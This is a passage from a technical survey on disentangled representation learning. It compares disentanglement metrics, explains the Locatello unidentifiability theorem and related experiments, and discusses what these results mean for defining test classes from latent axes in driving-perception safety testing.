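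The modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer works in the other direction. For axis *j*, let $v_{k^*}$ be the factor with which the axis shares the most information. The axis scores

$$1-\frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*}I(z_j;v_k)^2}{(K-1)\,I(z_j;v_{k^*})^2},$$

and the final score is the average over axes. This rewards one factor per axis. Squaring makes small amounts of mixing almost disappear, and because the score uses ratios, an axis with hardly any information can do well. Carbonneau and colleagues found it too optimistic in most of their experiments.

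DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, the three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed. A regression or a set of decision trees predicts each factor from the whole code, and the evaluator records the importance $R_{jk}$ of axis *j* for predicting factor *k*. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $p_{jk}$, and the disentanglement of the axis is

$$D_j=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{jk}\log_K p_{jk}.$$

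An axis's disentanglement score is 1 if the axis matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average across axes, weighted by each axis's total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, which scores 1 if only one axis matters for it. Informativeness measures how accurately the whole code predicts the factors.

The mean correlation coefficient pairs each factor with a different axis, choosing the pairing π that gives the highest total correlation:

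$$\frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathrm{corr}(v_k,z_{\pi(k)})\big|.$$

This coefficient is popular in research on when hidden factors can be recovered. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found 62 papers in that field from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 used this coefficient, nine used *R*² and two used DCI.

Because the scores measure different properties, they can rank the same models in opposite orders. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) shows two models of 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE had a mutual information gap of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the DIP-VAE-I had 0.33 and 0.94. This may be because DIP-VAE-I tends to split a factor across several axes, which lowers the gap but leaves each axis with one factor. For a tester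 who wants pure intervals, the DIP-VAE-I looks like the better choice.

### Scores and purity for two rotated axes

The earlier example with darkness and rain allows a direct comparison between scores and class purity. When the axes are rotated by θ, the squared correlation of *u* with darkness is cos² θ and its squared correlation with rain is sin² θ. Using these as importances, DCI disentanglement is

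$$D=1+\cos^2\theta\,\log_2\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta\,\log_2\sin^2\theta.$$

At 10° the importances are 0.97 and 0.03, which gives a score of 0.80. The other axis has the same two values in reverse, so the average is also 0.80. Importances from a trained predictor would differ somewhat. The table also gives the other scores for a large sample. Modularity is calculated with exact mutual information, and the gap with 20 bins that hold equal numbers of points.

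| | 10° | 20° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mean correlation coefficient | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| SAP | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Mutual information gap | at most 0.58 | at most 0.36 | 0 |
| Purity, upper half | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| Purity, top 5% | 86% | 72% | 40% |

A rotation of 20° does not change the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores. When darkness is fixed, only rain varies, and it moves *u* by sin θ and *v* by cos θ. Below 45°, *u* always moves less, so the evaluator identifies the fixed factor every time. At 45°, the two axes move equally, so the evaluator does no better than chance.

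At a rotation of 20°, the same code scores from at most 0.36 to 1, depending on the metric, while 28% of the images in its top 5% interval are not among the darkest 5%. DCI disentanglement is much more sensitive to small rotations than purity is. At 45° it is zero, although three quarters of the images in the upper half are still dark. A tester can't calculate purity from any of these scores without knowing how the axes are mixed and how narrow the class is.

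### Why an average cannot certify one class

The scores also average over axes or factors, while a safety engineer usually asks about one class. Suppose a model has ten equally important factors and ten axes. Eight axes follow their factors exactly, and the two for darkness and rain are rotated by 45°. Each of these two axes matters equally for darkness and rain and not for the other eight factors, so its disentanglement is 1 − log<sub>10</sub> 2, or 0.70. The average over all ten axes is still 0.94.

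The top 5% class for darkness is less pure in the model that scores 0.94 (40%) than in the two-axis model at 10° (86%), even though the two-axis model scores only 0.80. Scores from data sets with different numbers of factors aren't comparable either, because an equal mixture of two factors scores 0 when there are only two factors and 0.70 when there are ten.

Reporting each axis's score separately would reveal the two mixed axes. It still wouldn't certify any single interval, because each score summarises a whole axis. An axis might follow darkness closely in daylight but respond to headlights at night, and the intervals at the dark end matter most. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the cuts between intervals are in the right places.

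Measuring the purity itself is simpler. If someone labels 100 images drawn at random from the interval and 90 are dark, the 95% confidence interval for the purity is about 82% to 95%. This takes far fewer labels than most of the scores and directly measures what the engineer wants to know.

### Testing the scores with constructed encoders

When a trained model gets a surprising score, the cause may be the model or the scoring method. Joshi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by not training encoders. They drew factor values at random and converted them into codes with formulas, so they knew in advance whether each code was disentangled. Most experiments used five factors, 1,000 samples and five repetitions.

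Some codes were rescaled copies of the factors, and others were linear mixtures of them, lacked some factors, had surplus axes or were pure noise. Joshi and colleagues focused on the mean correlation coefficient, DCI disentanglement and *R*², here the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole code explains. They wanted a score to stay the same when the factors became correlated, fall only when the code lost real information, ignore surplus axes, and be near zero for noise. None of the scores met all four requirements.

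#### Correlated factors

Entangled codes reached 0.97 on the mean correlation coefficient when the factors were strongly correlated, because correlation between factors can itself raise the score. For example, if *u* is darkness plus half of rain and *v* is rain plus half of darkness, the coefficient is 0.89 when darkness and rain are independent. It rises to 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the formulas for *u* and *v* have not changed. Joshi and colleagues prove that for mixtures like this the coefficient approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

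The high value is still partly informative for a tester, because purity also rises when most wet images in the data are dark. With a correlation of 0.9, the upper half of *u* is 95% dark. But a third of the dark, dry images fall in the lower half, which the tester would label "light". If the system is then used in a region where darkness and rain are independent, the purity of the same upper interval falls to 85%.

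With ten factors, DCI disentanglement dropped to nearly zero even when a code was only moderately mixed, which made such a code hard to tell from a useless one.

#### Lost and redundant factors

In another experiment, the codes contained perfect copies of some of ten independent factors and no information about the rest. The mean correlation coefficient was 1.0 even when the codes contained only one factor, because it averages only over factors that have a match in the codes.

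Joshi and colleagues also report perfect DCI disentanglement with nine of the ten factors lost. In their proof, no axis helps to predict a lost factor, so the factor's importances are all zero and it drops out of the weighted average. However, they describe the score in one plot's caption as declining steadily as factors disappear. The difference may come from the software. Common implementations of boosted trees rescale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the predictions are worthless. With a single axis left, that axis would then appear equally important for all ten factors, and its disentanglement would be 0 instead of 1. *R*² fell to about 0.1, as it should.

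When a code loses a factor, it leaves a hidden gap in test coverage, just as it does when it doesn't encode distant pedestrians. Suppose the remaining axis follows darkness and has 20 intervals, and heavy rain appears in 2% of the images, independently of darkness. A test suite with one random image from each interval has full coverage but a 67% chance (0.98<sup>20</sup>) of containing no heavy rain. The disentanglement score is perfect despite this gap. Calculating informativeness separately for each factor would reveal the gap if rain is on the list of factors.

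Losing a listed factor is sometimes harmless. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage. Only two of the four factors can vary freely, so a code that contains only temperature and current loses no information. *R*² and DCI disentanglement detected that a factor was redundant when one other factor determined it, as with resistance, but no score detected this when two others determined it jointly, as with voltage.

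Camera images have such factors too. A pedestrian's height and distance together determine their apparent size, which is their height in pixels. Apparent size can therefore be computed from a code with separate axes for height and distance, but the test class "pedestrians less than 30 pixels tall" is not an interval on either axis. Whether a tester should want an axis for apparent size depends on the requirement and can't be determined from a score.

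#### Surplus axes and noise

Trained encoders often have more axes than there are listed factors, which makes the scores unreliable. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of axes in a linearly mixed code from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the code was as entangled as before. For codes that spread each factor over more axes of its own, the mean correlation coefficient fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, even though the factors remained fully recoverable.

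With few labelled samples, even noise can score well. The mean correlation coefficient chooses the best pairing, and among many axes some will correlate with a factor by chance. For *m* axes and *n* samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate the result for pure noise as at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

They observed 0.83 with half as many axes as samples and advise against trusting the coefficient when *m*/*n* exceeds 0.1. That rule is too general, because the formula depends on ln *m* rather than *m*. The values they tabulate correspond to ten axes, so 0.83 comes from 20 samples. With 1,000 axes and 2,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives 0.08. Their other advice, to report the score of a random code of the same size for comparison, works in either case. Carbonneau and colleagues found a similar problem with DCI. Its disentanglement and completeness scores for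 pure noise were above 0.3 when the predictor was a lasso regression, which sets most of its weights to zero.

Joshi and colleagues recommend *R*² when factors are correlated. *R*² is a sensible check of whether a code has kept the factors, but it doesn't help with latent intervals, because a regression on the whole code can undo any rotation. In the darkness and rain example, *R*² is 1 at every angle, including 45°.

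### What the scores require

All of these scores need ground-truth factors. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also need images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary. A program that draws dSprites can easily produce such images, but a collection of road images rarely provides them. Locatello and colleagues used 15,000 batches of 64 images or image pairs for each of these two scores.

The other scores work with ordinary labelled images, and Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 or more. Scores computed twice on samples of that size agreed well. With 100 images they were much less stable, though the FactorVAE score was affected less than most.

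A tester who turned to latent axes because there was no specification has neither the list of factors nor the labels needed for scoring. If an axis mixes darkness with dirt on the lens and dirt isn't on the list, the axis can still get a perfect disentanglement score. Simulated images come with a complete list, but a score measured on them applies only to the encoder's behaviour on such images.

### Vision-language models as judges

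A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, could supply both the list of factors and the labels. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, as part of a benchmark for sequential data such as video. GPT-4o first described how the videos in many pairs differed. A language model grouped these descriptions into factors such as hair colour or lighting. GPT-4o then proposed possible values for each factor and chose one for every video.

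They checked the labels against human ones on 100 clips of people talking, taken from a collection of real interviews called VoxCeleb.

| Factor | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Sex | 100% |
| Background colour | 92% |
| Hair colour | 84% |
| Hair style | 81% |
| Lighting | 72% |
| Shirt colour | 63% |

Lighting is the factor in this list that matters most for a driving system. If the labels are right 72% of the time for every lighting value, a class containing only dimly lit clips would appear about 72% pure. Barami and colleagues attribute the low figures for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which also affects human judgement. Newer models would probably do better, but they couldn't remove an ambiguity in the categories themselves.

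Barami and colleagues tested whether such labels can replace true ones in scoring by ranking six disentanglement methods twice on two artificial video data sets, once using the true factors and once relying on GPT-4o throughout. Each method's result was the average of four scores. Three were versions of disentanglement, completeness and informativeness adapted to sequences. The fourth came from a test that keeps one factor's part of the code, changes the rest, and checks which factors change in the decoded video.

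They describe the agreement as almost perfect. The rank correlation calculated from their published scores is 1.0 on Sprites, a set of animated game characters, and 0.83 on a video version of 3D Shapes. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there are only six methods and some of their scores are far apart. Agreement on the disentanglement score alone was weaker on 3D Shapes, at about 0.66, and one method moved from last place to third.

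Using GPT-4o's labels instead of the true labels changed the scores much more than the ranking of the methods. On Sprites, the best method's disentanglement score was 0.89 with true labels and 0.43 with GPT-4o's. A developer choosing between methods could perhaps accept this difference, but a tester who requires a minimum score could not use the two kinds of label interchangeably.

Automatic discovery may also miss rare conditions. Barami and colleagues let the user set how often a factor must vary to be listed, and give 10% of comparisons as an example. If heavy rain appears in 2% of videos, only about 4% of random pairs differ in it, so this threshold would exclude it. The user can add heavy rain by hand, and the model will then label it. But this requires someone to state the condition in words, and the tester can then use the labels to select the rainy images without a latent axis.

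## Why unlabelled data cannot fix the axes

β-VAE and its successors learn from images alone, and known factors come in only when someone scores the result. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can find the right axes for every possible data set. They also trained more than 12,000 models to see how well the methods work in practice.

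### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous. Let *z* = (*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>d</sub>) be two or more such factors, with density *p*(*z*) = ∏ *p*(*z*<sub>i</sub>). Then there are infinitely many reversible functions *f* that turn every set of factor values into another possible set and meet two conditions:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u,$$

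$$P(z\le u)=P(f(z)\le u)\quad\text{for all } u.$$

The first condition means that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of *f*(*z*), so each new coordinate mixes all the factors. The second means that the new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the factors, so they are independent too.

The first condition requires only nonzero mixing, although Locatello and colleagues call *z* and *f*(*z*) "completely entangled". With two normally distributed factors, a one-degree rotation satisfies the condition but would hardly affect a test class. The theorem matters for testing because the same construction also produces strong mixing.

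### The proof

Rotating normally distributed factors leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as in the earlier example with darkness and rain. Other distributions don't have this symmetry. If two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and a rotated square no longer fits the original one. The proof gets round this by converting the factors to normal variables first:

1. Replace each factor value by the share of the distribution that lies below it. Every factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
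2. Replace each share by the value of a standard normal variable that has the same share below it.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix *A* that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects, so the result is again a set of independent standard normal variables.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1, which restores the original distribution of each factor.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each coordinate separately, so only step 3 mixes them. Coordinate *i* of the result depends on factor *j* through the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub>. No entry is zero, so every coordinate depends on every factor.

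Suitable matrices are easy to construct. Take a vector *v* of length 1 in which no entry is 0 or ±1/√2, and set *A* = *I* − 2*vv*<sup>T</sup>. The diagonal entries are 1 − 2*v*<sub>i</sub>² and the others are −2*v*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> (the published proof leaves out this 2). There are infinitely many choices of *v*, hence infinitely many functions *f*. For three factors, a vector with equal entries gives

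$$A=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&-2\\-2&1&-2\\-2&-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, suppose the two factors are an object's horizontal and vertical positions, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and *A* is a rotation by 45°. The table shows the result of each step for two images.

| | Object at (0.9, 0.5) | Object at (0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to normal values | (1.28, 0) | (1.28, 1.28) |
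| Rotate by 45° | (0.91, −0.91) | (1.81, 0) |
| Convert back | (0.82, 0.18) | (0.97, 0.50) |

Only the vertical position differs between the two images, but both new coordinates change. Over the whole data set, the new coordinates are still independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

### Why more images do not help

Suppose one model draws factor values *z* and has a decoder *D* that turns them into the image *D*(*z*). A second model draws values *ẑ* from the same distribution, and its decoder first applies the inverse of *f* and then *D*. An image that has the code *z* in the first model has the code *f*(*z*) in the second. Because *f* preserves all probabilities, both models produce every image with the same probability:

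$$P(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz=\int p(x\mid\hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z .$$

A code that is disentangled with respect to *z* is entangled with respect to *ẑ*, and images alone do not determine whether a method should match *z* or *ẑ*.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite unlabelled data. With labelled data, by contrast, some simple classifiers are certain to approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows.

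Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the difficulty with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. It is 84% both when μ = σ = 1 and when μ = σ = 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings. Hyvärinen et al. call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data.

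The second model need not be more complicated than the first. A variational autoencoder usually has a standard normal prior, so *f* can be the matrix *A* alone. If the decoder's first layer multiplies the code by a weight matrix *W*, the second model's decoder can use *WA*<sup>T</sup> instead, with no extra neurons and all other weights unchanged.

In the darkness and rain example, counting the images in each latent cell could not reveal the rotation. By the theorem, the same is true for any independent, continuous factors, because *z* and *f*(*z*) give every cell the same probability.

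### Forerunners in independent component analysis

Statisticians encountered this problem long before variational autoencoders. Independent component analysis tries to recover independent signals from measurements that mix them, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. The method can recover the voices up to order and scale if each recording is a weighted sum of them and at most one voice has a normal distribution. Two normally distributed signals have the rotational symmetry used in the proof above.

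This success does not carry over to mixtures that aren't weighted sums. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form, and described how to construct families of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* traces the basic construction to Darmois (1952).

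Take two measurements, for example the brightness *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> of two neighbouring pixels. Keep *x*<sub>1</sub> as the first component. For the second, take the share of images with the same *x*<sub>1</sub> in which the second pixel is darker:

$$y_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1).$$

This share is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of *x*<sub>1</sub>, so *y*<sub>2</sub> is independent of *x*<sub>1</sub>. For each further measurement, the component is the same kind of share, computed among images that agree on all the earlier measurements. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component. A tester who relied on independence alone would have to accept the brightness of the top left pixel as a factor of road scenes.

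The 2019 theorem adds a construction in which every new coordinate mixes every factor. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the same sequence of steps a "rotated-Gaussian" map.

Gresele and colleagues also note that Darmois's construction produces independent components even if the true factors are dependent. Locatello and colleagues had proved their theorem only for independent factors, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues conclude that no fixed assumption about the distribution of the factors is enough to fix the axes when the images are independent draws with no further information. Even a designer who knew exactly how often snow and low temperatures occur together, and built this into the prior, could not be sure of getting a separate axis for each.

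### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary generative models, but a method may still succeed on a particular data set. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs inductive biases about both the model and the data. Inductive biases are assumptions that favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. An assumption in the model makes training settle on one solution, which follows the true factors only if the data have the right structure.

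Variational autoencoders already contain such an assumption, because the clouds that the encoder returns can be stretched only along the latent axes. Rotating the axes can therefore make the clouds fit worse, so the two models in the proof can differ on the training objective even though they assign the same probability to every image. Whether this favours the right axes depends on the data. Other assumptions restrict how the factors may affect the image, as in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026). The next section examines when they are enough.

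The theorem also requires factors with a density, which excludes categories such as shape in dSprites, but categories can have the same problem. Suppose that half of all images are dark and, independently, half are wet. The property "either dark or wet, but not both" also holds for half of the images and is independent of darkness. A model could therefore use darkness and this property as its two axes, and the counts would be the same as with darkness and wetness.

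### Two models, two sets of test classes

Suppose two teams train models on the same images. The first model's axes follow horizontal position, vertical position and size exactly, and the three-factor matrix above relates the second model's axes to these. Both models fit the images equally well, and in both, intervals of equal probability contain equal shares of the images.

The teams' classes are nevertheless very different. If both teams split each axis at the median, no half in the second model shares more than 73% of its images with any half in the first. If they split each axis into 20 intervals, an outermost interval in the second model shares at most about 36% of its images with any interval in the first. These figures don't depend on the distributions of the three factors, because the construction uses fractions of each distribution.

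The test results would also differ. If the network under test failed on 20% of the images in one outermost interval of the first model and on no other images, the first team would find a class with a 20% failure rate, but no interval on a single axis of the second model would have a rate above about 7%. The second team could retrain its model, get different axes again, and find that its earlier weak class no longer existed.

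The training images and the method do not determine the latent classes, so a coverage figure or failure rate for a class describes one trained model's partition. Repeating the test requires that model's encoder and cut points.

### The 12,000-model experiment

Equivalent models exist in theory, but training might still tend to find the disentangled one. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine such things as the initial weights. This produced 12,600 models, all with ten latent axes and the same network architecture.

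Locatello and colleagues used dSprites, three variants of it with random colours, noise or a patch of Munch's *The Scream* in the background, 3D Shapes, a set of car images and a set of toy images. They computed six scores for each model: the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, the mutual information gap, modularity, DCI disentanglement and SAP.

The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting.

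The exact percentages depend on the study's design, since a wider range of penalty strengths would have given penalty strength more influence. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range in advance, and some methods might have done better with other values. The large effect of the seed is still a practical problem, because a tester who trains one model cannot tell whether the run was lucky.

The quantities available without labels also did not identify the good runs. Locatello and colleagues compared the scores with the reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the full training objective and the estimated total correlation. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern.

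### Transferring settings from labelled data

A tester might instead choose a method and penalty strength on simulated images with known factors, then use them on road images. Locatello and colleagues simulated this strategy 10,000 times. Each time, they picked a data set, a score and a seed at random, and found the setting with the highest score. They then applied this setting with another seed and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model in the original study and its 2020 extension.

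| Where the chosen setting was compared | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Two randomly chosen models would give at least 50%, so reusing a setting on a new data set helped only a little. Good settings transferred reliably only between dSprites and its coloured variant, which are much more alike than simulated and real roads. Even with a good setting, runs vary widely in quality. Labels on the target data can help the tester choose among them, and Locatello (2021) found in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that very few labels were enough.

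The extension by Locatello and colleagues raised the total to more than 14,000 models. It added MPI3D, a data set with real photographs of a robotic arm, and a seventh score, which measures how far an axis can move when its own factor stays fixed and the others change. Settings chosen with this score generally transferred better, but it agreed poorly with the other scores, so it is hard to say what a tester would gain from it. The shares of variance remained at 37% and 59%, and the researchers still considered choosing a model without labels an unsolved problem.

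### Correlated mean codes

Locatello and colleagues also found a problem that directly affects latent partitions. Most of the methods penalise dependence between the axes of codes *sampled* from each image's cloud, but testers use the *mean* codes. They took 10,000 images from each data set, fitted a normal distribution to each kind of code, and calculated the total correlation from its covariances. As the penalty increased, total correlation generally fell for the sampled codes but rose for the mean codes.

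*Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) explains that the axes of the mean and sampled codes can differ in how correlated they are, because a sampled code is the mean code plus noise that is independent on each axis. As noted for DIP-VAE, this noise increases the variance of each axis but not the covariance between axes, so it lowers their correlation.

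Suppose the mean codes on two axes have a correlation of 0.8, which corresponds to a total correlation of 0.51 nats. If the mean codes have a variance of 0.9 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, the sampled codes have a correlation of 0.72 and a total correlation of 0.37 nats. If a stronger penalty reduces the variance of the mean codes to 0.1 and raises that of the noise to 0.9, the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.08 and a total correlation of 0.003 nats. The mean codes are as strongly correlated as before, but their correlation now adds almost nothing to the penalty. This probably explains how the correlation of mean codes can grow during training while barely increasing the loss.

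In the extension, the total correlation of the mean codes rose substantially as the penalty increased in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and less in FactorVAE. It was very high for AnnealedVAE. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the mean codes directly, kept it consistently low. DIP-VAE-II had nearly uncorrelated mean codes on 3D Shapes but not on dSprites or MPI3D.

Correlated mean codes spread images unevenly across the test cells. If two normally distributed axes have a correlation of 0.8 and each is split at the median, the high–high and low–low cells each hold about 40% of the images, and the other two hold about 10% each. With 20 intervals per axis, fewer than one image in ten million would fall in the top interval of one axis and the bottom interval of the other, compared with one in 400 if the axes were independent. The feasibility filter of Dola and colleagues assumes independent axes,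 so it can count such combinations as reachable, which would lower a test suite's coverage for lacking images that hardly exist.

In data sets such as dSprites, where the factors are independent, correlation between two informative axes also shows that they are not disentangled. If each axis encoded only one factor, and a different one from the other, their mean codes would be independent.

Part of the reported rise may come from axes that a tester would discard. Clapham and colleagues point out that nearly unused axes, which they call passive, can correlate with other axes. Total correlation ignores scale, so these correlations count however little the passive axes vary. For example, an axis whose mean codes have a variance of 0.001 adds only about 0.0005 nats to the KL divergence, far below the threshold of 0.01 that Dola and colleagues use. If its correlation with an informative axis is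 0.95, it still adds about 1.2 nats to the total correlation of the mean codes. Clapham and colleagues found that rescaling passive axes and keeping them gave small but consistent improvements in classification, so these axes retain some information.

Testers can check for this problem without labels by calculating the correlations between the mean codes of the retained axes. DIP-VAE-I is one way to reduce these correlations. But the axes can be wrong even when the mean codes are uncorrelated, because the mixed codes in the theorem are fully independent.

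### Choosing models that agree with each other

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to choose models without labels. The method assumes that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones are each entangled differently. If this holds, a model whose axes match those of other training runs is more likely to be disentangled.

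Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, trains several models with the same settings and different seeds, then compares them in pairs. Let *R*(*a*, *b*) be the similarity between axis *a* of one model and axis *b* of the other, ignoring sign. The score for the pair is

$$\frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\Bigg[\sum_b\frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)}+\sum_a\frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\Bigg],$$

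where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of informative axes in the two models and the outer sums include only those axes. Each model's final score is the median over its comparisons. With correlation as the measure of similarity, two models with the same axes in a different order score 1. Two models with two axes each, rotated by 45° relative to each other, score 0.35. Duan and colleagues also tried measuring similarity with a regression, which worked slightly better.

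They evaluated 5,400 models, including many from the study by Locatello and colleagues. Their ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four scores that use known factors. This rose to 0.60 when they compared models across all settings instead of within one. The average correlation among the four scores themselves was only slightly higher, at 0.67. The correlation between their ranking and the mutual information gap alone ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the method, the data set and the version of the ranking.

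In some cases the ranking seemed more reliable than a score based on known factors. A β-TCVAE and a β-VAE had almost the same FactorVAE scores (0.77 and 0.75), but the new method gave them 0.44 and 0.61. The β-VAE was clearly better disentangled, judging by the two models' decoded images.

These results are much better than those from reconstruction error or transferred settings, but they do not contradict the theorem. The ranking measures agreement between runs, so if training always led to the same rotated axes, every pair would score 1 and the tester would confidently choose an entangled model. Duan and colleagues rely on a theory of why variational autoencoders tend to find disentangled axes, and the ranking is only as reliable as that theory's assumptions about the data.

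Agreement on a disentangled code may not give the tester the required classes either. Duan and colleagues consider it equally valid to describe colour by hue and saturation or by red, green and blue. A requirement about red traffic lights is easier to express with hue, because the red, green and blue axes require a combination of high red, low green and low blue.

They also list several practical limits:

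- The ranking cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because the good one resembles none of the others.
- It doesn't penalise a model that leaves out factors, and such models often score higher than complete ones.
- It assumes that factors vary along a line, which excludes directions and unordered categories.
- It requires many training runs. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* puts the usual number at between 5 and 50 models per setting (*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, 2020).

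Missing factors are the most serious of these limits for safety testing, because the axes from different runs can match perfectly even when every run leaves out distant pedestrians.

Researchers still use the method. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies it to models used to find concepts inside language models, and reports that the method's scores typically rise and fall with the mean correlation coefficient. But the paper also describes choosing models without labels as notoriously difficult.

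A tester can also check whether latent classes are reproducible by training several models, matching their axes, and counting how many images the corresponding intervals share. If the top 5% intervals contain mostly different images from run to run, the classes depend on the seed, and the tester can learn little about the world from a failure rate for one of them. If the intervals contain the same images, the classes are reproducible, but someone still has to look at the images or compare them with labels to find out which condition they represent.

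## What the data must be like for the axes to be recoverable

The theorem implies that a model with rotated axes can fit the images as well as one whose axes follow the factors. Yet β-VAEs trained on benchmark images often learn axes that do follow the factors. In 2018, Burgess and colleagues still described the cause as unknown. Researchers have since traced much of the effect to the shape of the distributions the encoder outputs, and have worked out what the images must be like for that shape to favour the right axes.

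### Clouds that stretch only along the axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that, if the prior is a standard normal distribution, rotating all the codes and clouds and undoing the rotation inside the decoder leaves the training objective unchanged. A real autoencoder usually can't rotate them this way, because its clouds can stretch only along the latent axes. Designers presumably chose this restriction to keep the computation simple, which is why the title says "by accident".

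The restriction matters because a cloud works best if it fills the region of codes that the decoder turns into nearly the same image. This region extends further in directions where the image changes more slowly. If the region is an ellipse tilted relative to the axes, a cloud parallel to the axes fits it badly. Rolínek and colleagues show that training reduces the resulting loss by making different axes change the image in orthogonal directions. Two changes are orthogonal if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding the products gives zero, so changes that affect separate sets of pixels are always orthogonal.

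Gresele and colleagues had proposed orthogonality as an assumption about how factors act on the data, under the name independent mechanism analysis. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, connected the two ideas. They prove that if the decoder assumes very little pixel noise, the objective for an image is approximately its log-likelihood minus the penalty

$$c=\sum_k \ln\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\right\rVert-\ln\left|\det J_f\right| ,$$

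where *f* is the decoder and *J*<sub>f</sub> is the matrix of its derivatives. The penalty is zero if the axes change the image in orthogonal directions and positive otherwise. Two models with the same likelihood can therefore differ in their penalties.

In the darkness and rain example, suppose the two factors change the image in orthogonal directions and the squared change is four times as large for darkness. The penalty is then zero for axes aligned with the factors and ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats, for axes rotated by 45°. If both factors change the image equally strongly, the penalty is zero at every angle, so training does not favor the aligned axes.

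This seems to leave horizontal and vertical position in dSprites unexplained, because they affect the image about equally. A difference may still come from their distribution. Positions are uniform, while the prior is normal, so the decoder has to stretch the middle of each axis and compress the ends. For an object near the left edge but halfway up, a small step along the vertical axis then changes the image more than the same step along the horizontal axis. For a shape such as an upright square, rotating the axes by 45° increases the loss by about 0.31 nats on average.

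Reizinger and colleagues tested the idea on images of simple sprites that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. They left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause difficulties. The best ordinary variational autoencoder found axes that had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with the four varying factors. In a separate experiment, they distorted synthetic data so that the factors no longer acted orthogonally, and recovery got worse.

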